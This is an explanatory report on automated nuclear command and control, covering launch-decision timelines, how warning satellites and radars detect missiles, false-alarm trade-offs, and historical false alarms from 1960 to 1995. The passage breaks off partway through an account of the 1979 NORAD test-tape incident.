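# Automated nuclear command and control today: what is automated, how it fails and how it is tested

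## The nuclear warning and response chain, and what automation means in it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a country's leaders receive warning of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons needs some version of it. The American system is the most useful example because it is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and an official projection that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

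The military services built the US nuclear command and control system piece by piece over decades, adding parts for separate purposes, beginning with radar stations for detecting Soviet bombers in the 1950s (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The Pentagon now groups the system's work into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces when an order comes, and managing them day to day so they are ready for one. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and most of the system exists to inform that decision and carry it out.

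### The chain, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by former Minuteman missile launch officer Bruce Blair, gives a public timetable for a Russian attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), starting at launch. About a minute later, an American satellite detects the heat of the missiles' exhaust. It sends the reading to ground stations, where computers process it and pass the result to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the war room in the Pentagon.

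By minute four, warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command have to report their confidence that missiles threaten North America as none, medium or high. If they report medium or high, officers bring the president and any advisers they can reach onto an emergency call, one of a scripted series known as threat conferences. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to describe the threat, the options for a response and the likely deaths, and to recommend an option. Ground radars pick up the missiles from about minute ten, and computers revise their predictions of where the warheads will land.

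If the president chooses to fire, he names an option and reads out a code that proves his identity. The war room turns his choice into a short coded order and transmits it. Launch crews check the order against codes in their own safes, unlock the missiles and fire. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) points out that nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

Blair made no such timetable for submarine-launched missiles. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for a submarine-launched one. The right-hand column below is therefore based on an assumed flight time of 15 minutes and Blair's durations for the military steps.

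| Step | Intercontinental missile (Blair) | Submarine-launched missile (15-minute flight assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | minute 1 | minute 1 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | by minute 4 | by minute 4 |
| Officers notify the president and gather advisers | 4–9 | 4–5, together with the two steps below |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | as above |
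| President deliberates | 10–17 | as above |
| Radars confirm the attack | 10–15 | depends on the launch point |
| President gives the order; the war room sends it; crews authenticate it | 17–22 | 5–10 |
| American ICBMs leave their silos | 22–27 | 10–15 |
| Incoming warheads begin to land | 27–30 | 15 |

The middle column, read from the bottom up, shows where the deadline comes from. Emptying the silos takes about five minutes, and the order takes about five more to reach the crews and pass their checks. A president who wants every ICBM away before the first warhead lands therefore has to decide ten minutes before impact. That is tight with a 30-minute flight, and a 15-minute flight leaves about one minute after the first confidence report, which is too short to get advisers on the line. Knight-Boyle quotes Ronald Reagan's memoirs, which put the time to decide at six minutes.

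Estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ even for the slower attack. Blair's timetable allows seven minutes of deliberation. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces put it at under ten minutes, but that includes the time to absorb the information and review the options. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, once officers have established that the attack is real. These are all outsiders' reconstructions, and the range between them gives a fair idea of how uncertain they are.

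American submarines do not face this deadline because an attacker cannot easily find them. On Blair's timetable, their missiles would start to launch only around minute 35, after the first warheads had landed. The deadline comes from the ICBMs, which sit in fixed silos at known locations.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

American nuclear forces work under what officials call the "always/never" requirement: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never detonate or launch by accident or without that order. Hays uses the technical terms positive control and negative control, respectively, for these two halves. They conflict in the hardware because each lock added to prevent an unauthorised launch can also malfunction and block an authorised one.

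Warning systems face a related conflict between missing a real attack, or reporting it too late to matter, and raising a false alarm. For a given sensor, changing the alarm threshold to miss fewer attacks produces more false alarms, and vice versa. In an example with invented numbers (the real ones are secret), software scores each reading for its resemblance to a missile launch and sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Scores cluster around 0 when nothing is happening and around 3 during an attack, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. With the threshold at 1.5, the software misses about 7% of attacks and flags about 7% of harmless readings. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cuts the misses to 0.6% but raises the false alarms to 31%. Raising it to 2.5 cuts the false alarms to 0.6% but raises the misses to 31%.

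Better sensors help because they push the two clusters apart. Adding a second sensor that works on different physics also helps. The United States compares data from infrared satellites and radar, a method called dual phenomenology. If the software in the example sounded an alarm only when two independent sensors both read above 1.5, false alarms would fall from 7% to about 0.4%, but misses would rise to 13% because a low reading from either sensor would block a true warning. The second sensor also takes time. On Blair's timetable, the radars provide no data until minute ten, after the president has joined the call.

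Some attacks may never produce a score. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. Designers who worry about such attacks have a reason to make the system more sensitive, but that also produces more false alarms.

The two kinds of error do not correspond neatly to "always" and "never". A missed attack threatens "always", because it could destroy the weapons or the president before any order went out. But a launch in response to a false alarm would not violate "never", because the president would have ordered it, the codes would match and the locks would open as designed. Knight-Boyle makes a similar distinction when she rates the American system as strongly protected against accidental or unauthorised launch, while protection against a launch through miscalculation depends on the people involved.

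### Launching on warning, or waiting

How much a false alarm matters depends on what a country plans to do with a warning. Launch on warning means firing in retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Riding out an attack means absorbing it first and retaliating with whatever weapons survive. Launch under attack lies between the two, but writers define it inconsistently. Lewis uses it for firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, which is the same as launch on warning. Hays reserves it for firing after the first nuclear explosions on American or allied soil, with the rest of the attack still to come. The difference is large because an explosion is much harder to mistake than a radar track.

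The case for a prompt launch dates from the Cold War. American doctrine held that, to deter the Soviet Union, the United States had to be able to retaliate even against a massive attack that came with little warning. The case was stronger because American missiles in silos would not survive such an attack. Washington does not publish which course it would take today. According to Hays, its plans contain elements of all three, and the government deliberately keeps the choice vague so that no attacker can count on a delay. Russia also keeps a launch-on-warning option, and the Pentagon's recent annual reports on China describe the country moving in the same direction.

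Critics respond that haste creates the danger. A 2019 paper for the Carnegie Endowment argues that a president under this much time pressure might either fail to respond to a real attack or respond to a false alarm. It proposes that the president should instead be able to order a delayed response, an option it calls "decide under attack". A false alarm would then become clear when nothing exploded. However, the United States would have to accept the loss of many ICBMs and build communications that still worked after the first explosions. Cortino and Murphy note that experts often doubt whether the present systems would.

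Short warning is also the main source of pressure to automate. Physics fixes the flight time, so any minute a computer saves goes to the people further along the chain. By Blair's figures, detection already takes only about a minute and transmission almost no time. Most of the time between minute 4 and minute 17 is spent on officers reaching people, people briefing one another and a president thinking. Saving more minutes would therefore mean shortening the steps that depend most on judgement. Hays suggests that artificial intelligence could instead make the warning data clearer and so give more people longer to confer. Hays also reports other experts' worry that automated advice at this stage would make a miscalculation more likely, and no operational record supports either view.

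### Four kinds of task

"Automation" covers very different things along this chain, and a scheme from human factors research helps distinguish them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the tasks a machine can take over into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A single system can automate each of these to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

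The level of automation varies widely across the American chain. Satellites gather information with no person involved. Analysis is partly automated, with computers filtering the signals and predicting the points of impact, and officers deciding how much confidence the result deserves. Hays traces this use of automation to the early warning radars of the Cold War, whose returns were too cluttered for unaided operators to sort, and to the satellites of the 1970s, which relied on automatic recognition of a missile's heat signature. The president chooses the action, normally from options that planners prepared in advance. Execution is also partly automated, since crews must authenticate the order and act on it, after which the missiles launch on a pre-programmed schedule.

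Engineers describe the human role with three phrases. A person is in the loop if the system cannot take a given action until that person approves it. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while that person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if the system acts and nobody can intervene. People discussing this last arrangement usually bring up Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to send launch orders if an attack killed the leadership.

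The United States has committed itself to the strictest of the three. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American commitment is broader because "informing" a decision includes analysis, though how much analysis it covers depends on which actions count as critical. A president could keep a promise about the decision alone and still approve a launch based on analysis that no person had time to check. Parasuraman and colleagues give another reason for care, which is that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it, and can give them new work coordinating with the machine.

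The kind of software also matters. Rule-based software follows rules and thresholds that people wrote, so the same input gives the same output and an engineer can trace why. In machine learning, developers fit the software's behaviour to example data instead of writing the rules themselves. Both kinds can be brittle, meaning that they work well in familiar conditions and fail sharply in unfamiliar ones. Rule-based software fails in cases that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. The limits of a learned system are harder to find because they depend on what its examples covered, and nobody wrote them down. Missile warning is difficult for both kinds because no one has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so designers have to rely on test launches, space launches and simulations.

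### What outsiders can know

Public knowledge of the warning and response chain is pieced together from several kinds of sources. Budget documents show what the government buys, but not how the software treats an ambiguous reading. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $3.5 billion for missile warning and tracking from space and counted on a further $9.4 billion from separate legislation. Commanders describe their intentions in testimony to Congress. In 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, testified that it would use artificial intelligence "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Government auditors report on cost, delay and upkeep. Declassified records contain the most candid accounts of failure, but most are decades old. Hays's account of how a training tape set off an alert, for instance, relies on a 1979 memorandum from the secretary of defense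 to President Carter.

Interviews fill some of the gaps, but accounts of how the president is notified differ. Blair wrote that the head of Strategic Command might call the president's mobile phone. General Robert Kehler, who once held that post, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that notification follows a formal procedure. Both accounts may be true of different presidents or different occasions, but outsiders cannot check.

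The government classifies the president's guidance for nuclear planning, official information about alert levels, and the directives that govern how NC3 systems are certified. Details of the modern electronic locks on the weapons are not public either, and presumably neither are the settings that most directly affect false alarms, such as the threshold at which software flags a launch.

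## How satellites and radars detect a missile launch, and how they have misread one

Satellites can detect the infrared glow of a missile's exhaust while its motor burns. Once the motor stops, the warheads coast through space without a plume, and ground radars track them by their echoes. Software turns these signals into a report for officers on how many missiles there are, where they came from and where they are heading. In 1960, 1983 and 1995, that software misidentified the moon, sunlit clouds and a research rocket, respectively, as missiles, although the equipment was working largely as designed each time.

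### From a hot spot to a launch report

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites, which the United States began launching around 1970, detect a missile. Each satellite spins once every ten seconds and sweeps a line of about 6,000 infrared detectors across the earth. Each detector records the light from one square of ground after another, each about a kilometre across.

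The sensors work at wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, where the hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust emit most strongly. The same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb sunlight at those wavelengths, so the ground and low clouds look dark. They also hide the missile at first, so a DSP satellite cannot detect it until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres. This accounts for the first minute in Blair's timetable.

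The satellite's software filters out the part of the picture that changes gradually from place to place and compares what remains with a threshold. The satellite transmits only the readings above the threshold, about 0.5 per cent of what it collects. Computers on the ground then compare each reading with those from the same square ten seconds before and after. A missile flying at one kilometre per second covers ten kilometres in that time, so it has normally moved into another square, while a fire or a bright cloud has hardly moved. The software therefore looks for a hot spot that persists from scan to scan and travels as a rocket would.

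The next step is to identify the type of missile. Its plume brightens and fades in a pattern that depends on the motors, dipping when one stage drops away and the next ignites, so software can compare the pattern with profiles recorded from earlier launches. The type matters because a single satellite measures only the direction of the hot spot, not its distance. Using data on how fast that type of missile climbs, the software can convert a series of directions into a path, then trace it back to a launch point and forward to find the missile's heading. A second satellite with a different view removes much of the uncertainty. Forden and colleagues report that the United States used two extra DSP satellites partly to get more accurate trajectories over areas of special concern.

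Soviet satellites instead sent essentially all their raw data to the ground, at about 15 times DSP's rate, and covered a much smaller area. Forden and colleagues point out that this let operators build up a detailed record of what the earth looks like in the infrared. DSP's filter discarded most of that data before transmission, so engineers cannot study it later.

### From echoes to an impact point

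A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. Each millisecond of delay corresponds to 150 kilometres of distance. The direction of the beam gives the bearing and elevation, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed towards or away from the radar.

A single radar echo is weak evidence of a missile, since satellites, meteor trails and the northern lights also reflect radio waves. The software therefore tries to track the object. It predicts where the object should be when the radar next scans, accepts an echo close to that point as the same object, and refines the prediction. After the motor has stopped, gravity is almost the only force on the object, so the software can calculate the rest of its path from a few good measurements. If the path meets the ground, the software reports an impact point; otherwise, the object is a satellite.

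The predicted impact point is very sensitive to the missile's speed. By the standard equations of ballistic flight, a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres is travelling at about 7.2 kilometres per second when its motor stops. An error of one metre per second in that speed moves the predicted impact by about six kilometres, and an error of one per cent moves it by more than 400. Satellites lose sight of the missile at about the time its motor stops, so their estimate of the target is rough. Radars provide a better estimate, but the earth blocks their view until the warhead rises above the horizon. For a warhead 1,000 kilometres up, that happens only within about 3,400 kilometres of the radar, measured along the ground.

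### Choosing the threshold

Engineers describe the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms with two probabilities. The detection probability is the chance that the software flags a real missile, and the false-alarm probability is the chance that it flags a reading when there is no missile. Raising the threshold for flagging a reading lowers both, so the software gives fewer false alarms but misses more missiles.

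Even a tiny false-alarm probability produces frequent false alarms when the software makes enough checks. Suppose a hypothetical sensor has a million pixels and the software checks each one every ten seconds, making 8.64 billion checks a day. With one false alarm per billion checks, the sensor would produce about nine a day.

The table extends this example to other thresholds. It assumes that the random noise follows a bell curve and that a missile's plume is, on average, eight standard deviations brighter than the background.

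| Threshold, in standard deviations of the noise | False detections | Chance of missing the plume on one look |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 2,500 a day | 0.1% |
| 6 | about 9 a day | 2% |
| 7 | about one every three months | 16% |

None of these settings is good enough alone, so designers also require several detections in a row. Suppose the software needs detections on three successive scans, each within a hundred or so pixels of the last. At a threshold of 6, random noise would then produce a false report less than once in the age of the universe. That margin allows designers to lower the threshold. At 5, noise would produce a false report about once in 1,300 years, and the software would still detect 99.6% of plumes in three scans. Requiring three detections delays the report by 20 seconds.

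This arithmetic depends on the errors being independent of one another, as errors from electronic noise very nearly are. But a cloud that reflects the sun into the sensor is still bright ten and twenty seconds later, so a reflection that passes the first check will almost certainly pass the next two. Checking for movement helps, but less if the bright spot drifts or several clouds catch the light one after another. To guard against steady sources like these, designers have to anticipate what can resemble a missile, or check with a sensor that views the scene differently.

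### The systems in service

The United States now relies mainly on the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which has been replacing DSP since 2011. It consists of six satellites in geostationary orbit, each of which stays above one point on the equator, and sensors on other satellites whose elongated orbits give them a view of the Arctic. Each of the six carries one sensor that scans the globe and another that can stay pointed at a chosen region. The Space Force planned to launch the first satellite of the successor system, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, in 2025, then moved the date to 2026. It is also building a larger network of warning satellites in lower orbits.

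The United States has five ground-based Upgraded Early Warning Radars, in California, Massachusetts, Alaska, England and Greenland. They steer their beams electronically instead of turning an antenna, so they can search and track at the same time. The upgrade gave older radars new electronics and software, and a second function of supplying tracking data for missile defence.

Russia's satellite system, EKS or Kupol ("dome"), includes ground stations and two kinds of satellite, one in elongated orbits and one in geostationary orbit, according to Hendrickx's *EKS*. Russia has launched six of the first kind, known as Tundra. They can apparently detect a missile against the surface of the earth, which the first generation of Soviet warning satellites could not. *Early warning*, a status page from the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, lists four that may have been working in January 2026. Four would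 be enough to cover likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the planned ten.

Even the figure of four is uncertain, because outsiders have to infer a satellite's health from its movements. In December 2025, orbital data suggested that only one Tundra was still correcting its orbit. Other observers replied that all four had begun to drift west together in September, which looked like a planned manoeuvre. They added that the satellites' radio signals were consistent with normal operation.

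Russia depends less on satellites than the United States does. Its main radars are Voronezh models, and *Early warning* counts eleven of them in operation at eight sites, along with a few Soviet models. The count includes two at Armavir, in the south, which Ukrainian drones attacked in May 2024. The strike appears to have damaged both, and public evidence does not make clear whether they are working again.

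China's system is the newest of the three and the least documented. It has several large phased-array radars on Chinese territory and infrared warning satellites in geostationary orbit, whose launches China described as communications technology tests. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on China, it had at least three of these satellites in the early 2020s. In 2019 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system, but neither government has explained what that help involves. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that China can adopt new technology faster because it has less Cold War hardware to work around. China also has a much shorter public record of warnings, true or false.

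### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of American radars facing the Soviet Union across the Arctic, was new when it raised its best-known false alarm. On 5 October 1960, its radar at Thule in Greenland reported to NORAD that a massive Soviet attack was under way, with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent, according to Wright (2015) in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the radar reported dozens of missiles.

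Thule's radar had detected real echoes from the moon as it rose over Norway. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes strong reflections that appeared on the screens as targets, and a warning to NORAD's headquarters in Colorado Springs that left bombers waiting on their runways for orders. Thule's search radar swept two fan-shaped beams across the horizon, according to the reference article *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System*, so a missile coming over the pole would have climbed through the same part of the sky.

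The moon is about 384,400 kilometres away, much farther than any missile would be, so the computer most likely miscalculated the distance. A radar has to match each echo to the pulse that caused it. Radio waves take about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the computer times the echo from the most recent pulse, the moon appears much too close. For example, if the pulses were spaced to allow for echoes from up to 5,000 kilometres away, the moon would seem to be 4,400 kilometres away, a believable distance for a missile over the Arctic.

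On this explanation, the designers wrongly assumed that nothing beyond the radar's intended range would return an echo strong enough to matter. Repeated checks would not have exposed the mistake, because the moon was still there on every sweep. The 99.9 per cent figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because it could only account for explanations the designers had thought of, and these evidently did not include the moon.

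The people who handled the alarm drew on other knowledge. According to Time, Brainerd Holmes, the engineer in charge of the project, was at home in New Jersey when a telephone call woke him, and he listened to a description of the signals. At NORAD, the deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon of Canada, called off the alert. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* says he reasoned that Moscow would hardly bomb the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was in New York at the time. This is a popular retelling and not strong evidence for what Slemon was thinking, but Khrushchev was indeed there for a session of the United Nations.

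Radar engineers can guard against this fault by varying the spacing of the pulses, which makes a mistimed echo appear to jump while a true one stays steady. They can also have the software discount echoes from the moon's expected position. The moon kept rising in front of Thule's radar for decades without another such alarm on the public record, so its engineers evidently found a way to reject the echoes. The Air Force later replaced the original antennas with an electronically steered radar.

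### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), viewed American missile fields from the side. They flew in elongated orbits that took them high over northern Europe. From there the fields lay near the edge of the earth's disc, so a rising missile would appear against black space. At that shallow angle, sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds also had to pass through a long stretch of light-absorbing air. The designers had therefore considered false alarms from sunlight and chosen an orbit that should have prevented most of them.

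They also arranged for the satellites' periods of coverage to overlap. One satellite could watch the fields for about six hours a day, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). Four were enough for continuous coverage, but the full design had nine, partly so that glare would be less likely to blind every satellite in view at once. But of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The military accepted the system for service in 1982 with seven satellites in place, and the number did not reach nine until 1987.

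Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit when its sensor registered a bright infrared source in the direction of Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the site of a large missile field. Computers at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south of Moscow, classified the source as a missile launch and then reported more launches, five in all. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the detection of several missiles produced a "missile attack" warning, and that the system automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff. The satellites' designers had been proud that computers rather than people made the assessment.

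Forden and colleagues reconstructed the geometry. The satellite's orbit normally kept sunlight out of its sensor, but for a few minutes it let sunlight in. A line from the satellite through Malmstrom and on into space would have pointed straight at the sun. There were probably high clouds over Montana, and light from high clouds passes through much less absorbing air than light from low ones. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but close to the equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight at the satellite like mirrors. The software counted new launches as different clouds reflected the light.

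This is an outside reconstruction, not an official finding, but it fits Podvig's account of the Soviet inquiry, which concluded that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. So the hardware measured the light correctly, and the fault was an assumption about how bright reflected sunlight could be.

The officer in charge at Serpukhov-15 was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. His crew checked the equipment and the programs and found nothing wrong, but nobody could see a launch in the satellite's visual picture. Petrov reported to the command centre above his that the alarm was false. He later explained that he did not expect the United States to attack out of the blue or to start a war with only five missiles, and that he knew the system was new and false alarms happened.

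Petrov therefore relied mostly on information that the software did not use. The number of missiles was his weakest reason for doubting the alarm, because it depended on a guess about American strategy and would not have helped if more clouds had lit up. The visual picture was better evidence because it was a check on the measurement itself. Chatham House describes him as trusting his gut feeling, which understates the importance of the check his crew had just made.

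Podvig thinks that Petrov, whom popular accounts often credit with preventing a nuclear war, made the right call but that the danger has been somewhat exaggerated. Several higher command centres would have assessed the alarm, and alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity. Soviet procedure was also to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. On a warning alone, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the communication system to carry a launch order. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. If Podvig is right, a launch was unlikely, but alert levels could still have risen dangerously during a very tense autumn.

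The minister of defence received the inquiry's report, and engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union also stationed a warning satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic. It viewed the missile fields from a different direction, so the sun was unlikely to dazzle both kinds of satellite at once. Forden and colleagues treat this as a sign that the authorities had learned from the alarm. They may be right that the alarm influenced the move, perhaps by hastening it, but the plan predated the alarm. According to Podvig's 2002 history, Moscow had registered the orbital position in 1981 for a planned second generation of satellites.

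Petrov came under investigation. He believed the investigators wanted to blame a person to avoid admitting that the system had gone into service with flaws.

### A research rocket from Norway, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It flew north and rose to about 1,450 kilometres. A Russian early warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, detected the rocket, and by all indications the system generated an alarm.

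The radar could measure the rocket's height and speed, but its resolution was too coarse to identify the type of rocket. Forden and colleagues compared the flight with that of an American Trident missile launched from a submarine and found a series of unlucky resemblances. The rocket's first two stages fell away too low for the radar to see. The spent third stage coasted up over the radar's horizon, trailing the rest of the rocket by about the same distance as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed at a height and speed typical of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nose cone at about the point where a Trident would. Forden and colleagues think Russian computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm at this combination.

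The rocket was heading away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A Trident on that path could have been carrying warheads meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The software wrongly assumed that anything that flew like a Trident was one. Experience with more than 600 earlier launches from Andøya did not help, because none of those rockets was as large as the Black Brant XII.

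Norway had warned Russia of the launch. The notice covered a period of weeks because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions, and it probably never reached the radar's operators. They ended the alert after tracking the rocket for about ten minutes, when it was near its highest point and clearly not approaching Russia. Forden and colleagues believe that satellite data also helped rule out an attack. Russia had a full set of satellites watching the American missile fields at the time, and they would have shown that no missiles had taken off.

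What happened higher up is disputed. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time to confer with his commanders. The more frightening accounts are based on that statement. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects many of them, including one by Peter Pry, a former CIA official, who called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". The US military's European Command (EUCOM) gives a similar account in a history item, in which Russian nuclear forces went on alert and the briefcase was carried to Yeltsin.

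Pavel Podvig, whose research is the source of much of what outsiders know about the Soviet system, doubts most of this. He told Russia Matters that he would rate the danger at perhaps 3 out of 10. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin a day later. Russia was fighting badly in Chechnya, which gave it a motive for a display, and a Russian newspaper suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear forces. Podvig has become more sceptical over the years. In *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005), he wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command, but by 2020 he thought that it had probably stopped at the command centre of the early warning forces.

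His other argument is more persuasive because it holds even if Yeltsin was telling the truth. He says that Russian procedure in 1995, as in 1983, was to wait for explosions, and that Russia would not have launched anything in response to a single missile. Even a president with an open briefcase could have issued only the preliminary command, and no account claims that Yeltsin did so. But this argument is about procedure in 1995, and since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have changed little, but he cannot confirm it. If they have changed, the same alarm today would be more dangerous than he thinks it was in 1995.

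The recorded changes after 1995 involved paperwork more than software. Norway revised how it notifies other countries of launches. Four years later it launched another research rocket. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time*, Russia's missile forces announced the same day that their sensors had detected the launch and confirmed that it posed no threat.

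## How warning data is sent and combined, and how faults spread through it

In the false alarms of 1960, 1983 and 1995, a sensor detected something real and software mistook it for missiles. False alarms can also start in the lines and computers that carry reports to commanders, when the sensors have detected nothing. The United States had serious alarms of this kind in 1961, 1979 and 1980. Each time, officers had a few minutes to work out whether they faced an attack or a breakdown.

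### From the sensors to the command posts

The Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system is the network that carries and merges American warning data. Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, and attack assessment is an estimate of its size and targets. NORAD uses the system to warn American and Canadian leaders of air, missile or space attacks, according to *Modernization Costs for NORAD Computers Understated*, a 1991 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

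The best public description of how the parts connect is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the alarms of June 1980. It describes four command posts that received warning data: NORAD in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and ICBMs; the war room in the Pentagon; and an alternate war room at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. The Air Force has replaced much of the equipment since, and outsiders cannot tell how closely the present layout resembles the old one.

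The warning satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which scanned the coasts for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and sent the results to the other three posts. If submarines attacked, a duty officer at SAC would therefore see two versions of the event, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD, but for a radar such as the one at Thule, SAC had only NORAD's version.

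Nearly all of this data came together in NORAD's computers, known collectively as the 427M system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counted 84 of them, running more than 10 million software instructions. Some received messages from the sensors, converted them into usable formats and sent the results to the command posts. GAO considered these computers the most critical because they controlled all communications. Others processed the warnings and produced the displays, or kept track of more than 4,000 objects in orbit. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use standard military computers that were poorly suited to processing data as it arrived. As a result, NORAD's programmers had to write more complicated software, and NORAD postponed 49 missile warning requirements because the computers lacked the capacity.

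Merging the reports, which engineers call sensor fusion, starts with deciding which ones describe the same object. The details of the American software are secret, but the general method is well known. A satellite report gives a time, a launch point and a heading, from which the software can predict when and where a radar should detect the missile. If a radar track appears close enough to the prediction, the software treats both reports as the same missile. It can mistakenly match a missile report with the radar track of a passing satellite if the tolerance is too loose, or count one missile twice if it is too tight. If no track appears where one should, the software can flag the disagreement, but only if its designers included a check for it.

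According to a summary on The IT Law Wiki, GAO found in 1986 that computers at the four command posts did not process and display warning data identically. Officers at different posts could therefore be looking at different information while discussing the same event by telephone.

### The lines that failed together, November 1961

Before the satellites, the United States relied on the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System to warn of a missile attack. Its radars would alert NORAD and SAC at least 15 minutes before impact, according to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, but only if the lines from the radars were working.

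On 24 November 1961, SAC's headquarters lost contact with the radars and with NORAD at the same moment, which raised the alarm. The lines were supposedly independent, so it seemed almost impossible that they had all broken down at once. The other explanation was that the Soviet Union had destroyed the radars and hit Colorado Springs. SAC's displays showed no missiles, because no data was arriving.

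*4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper report that the CIA later released from its files, gives the most detailed account of the response. The Berlin crisis was at its peak, although American intelligence had seen no Russian preparations for a strike. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, ordered his alert bombers to the runways. The lines came back after slightly more than four minutes, and it quickly became clear that nobody had attacked the radars or Colorado. Power let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after his first order, half of SAC's bombers were waiting to take off.

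SAC may also have learned the truth by other means. *Threatening Coincidence*, a short history by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, credits a bomber crew that contacted one of the radar sites directly. The blog Disaster-Wise (2014) mentions short-wave radio links. These accounts are compatible, since a crew would have needed a radio that did not depend on the telephone network.

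The lines had all passed through one relay station in Colorado. Mental Floss blames the failure there on an overheated motor, while Disaster-Wise blames a telephone technician's mistake. Neither is a primary record, so the immediate cause remains uncertain, but in either case the shared station explains why one fault affected all the lines.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of two lines is out of service for a thousandth of the time. If they fail independently, both are out for a millionth of the time, or about 30 seconds a year. If both also pass through a station that is out for one ten-thousandth of the time, SAC loses both for about 53 minutes a year. The station causes nearly all of that lost time, even though it is out for only a tenth as long as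 either line.

The remedy is to route the lines through different places, with separate power and maintenance. There is little public record of how soon the Air Force did this. By 1980, NORAD was sending the other command posts a continuous stream of routine messages, so that an interruption would reveal a broken line. These messages later carried a false alarm.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

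On 9 November 1979, technicians at NORAD's underground headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain were testing new warning software. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test used hundreds of artificial launch messages to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system. Somehow the simulated attack passed into the live warning display. NORAD's computers then sent it automatically, as they normally did with warnings, to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

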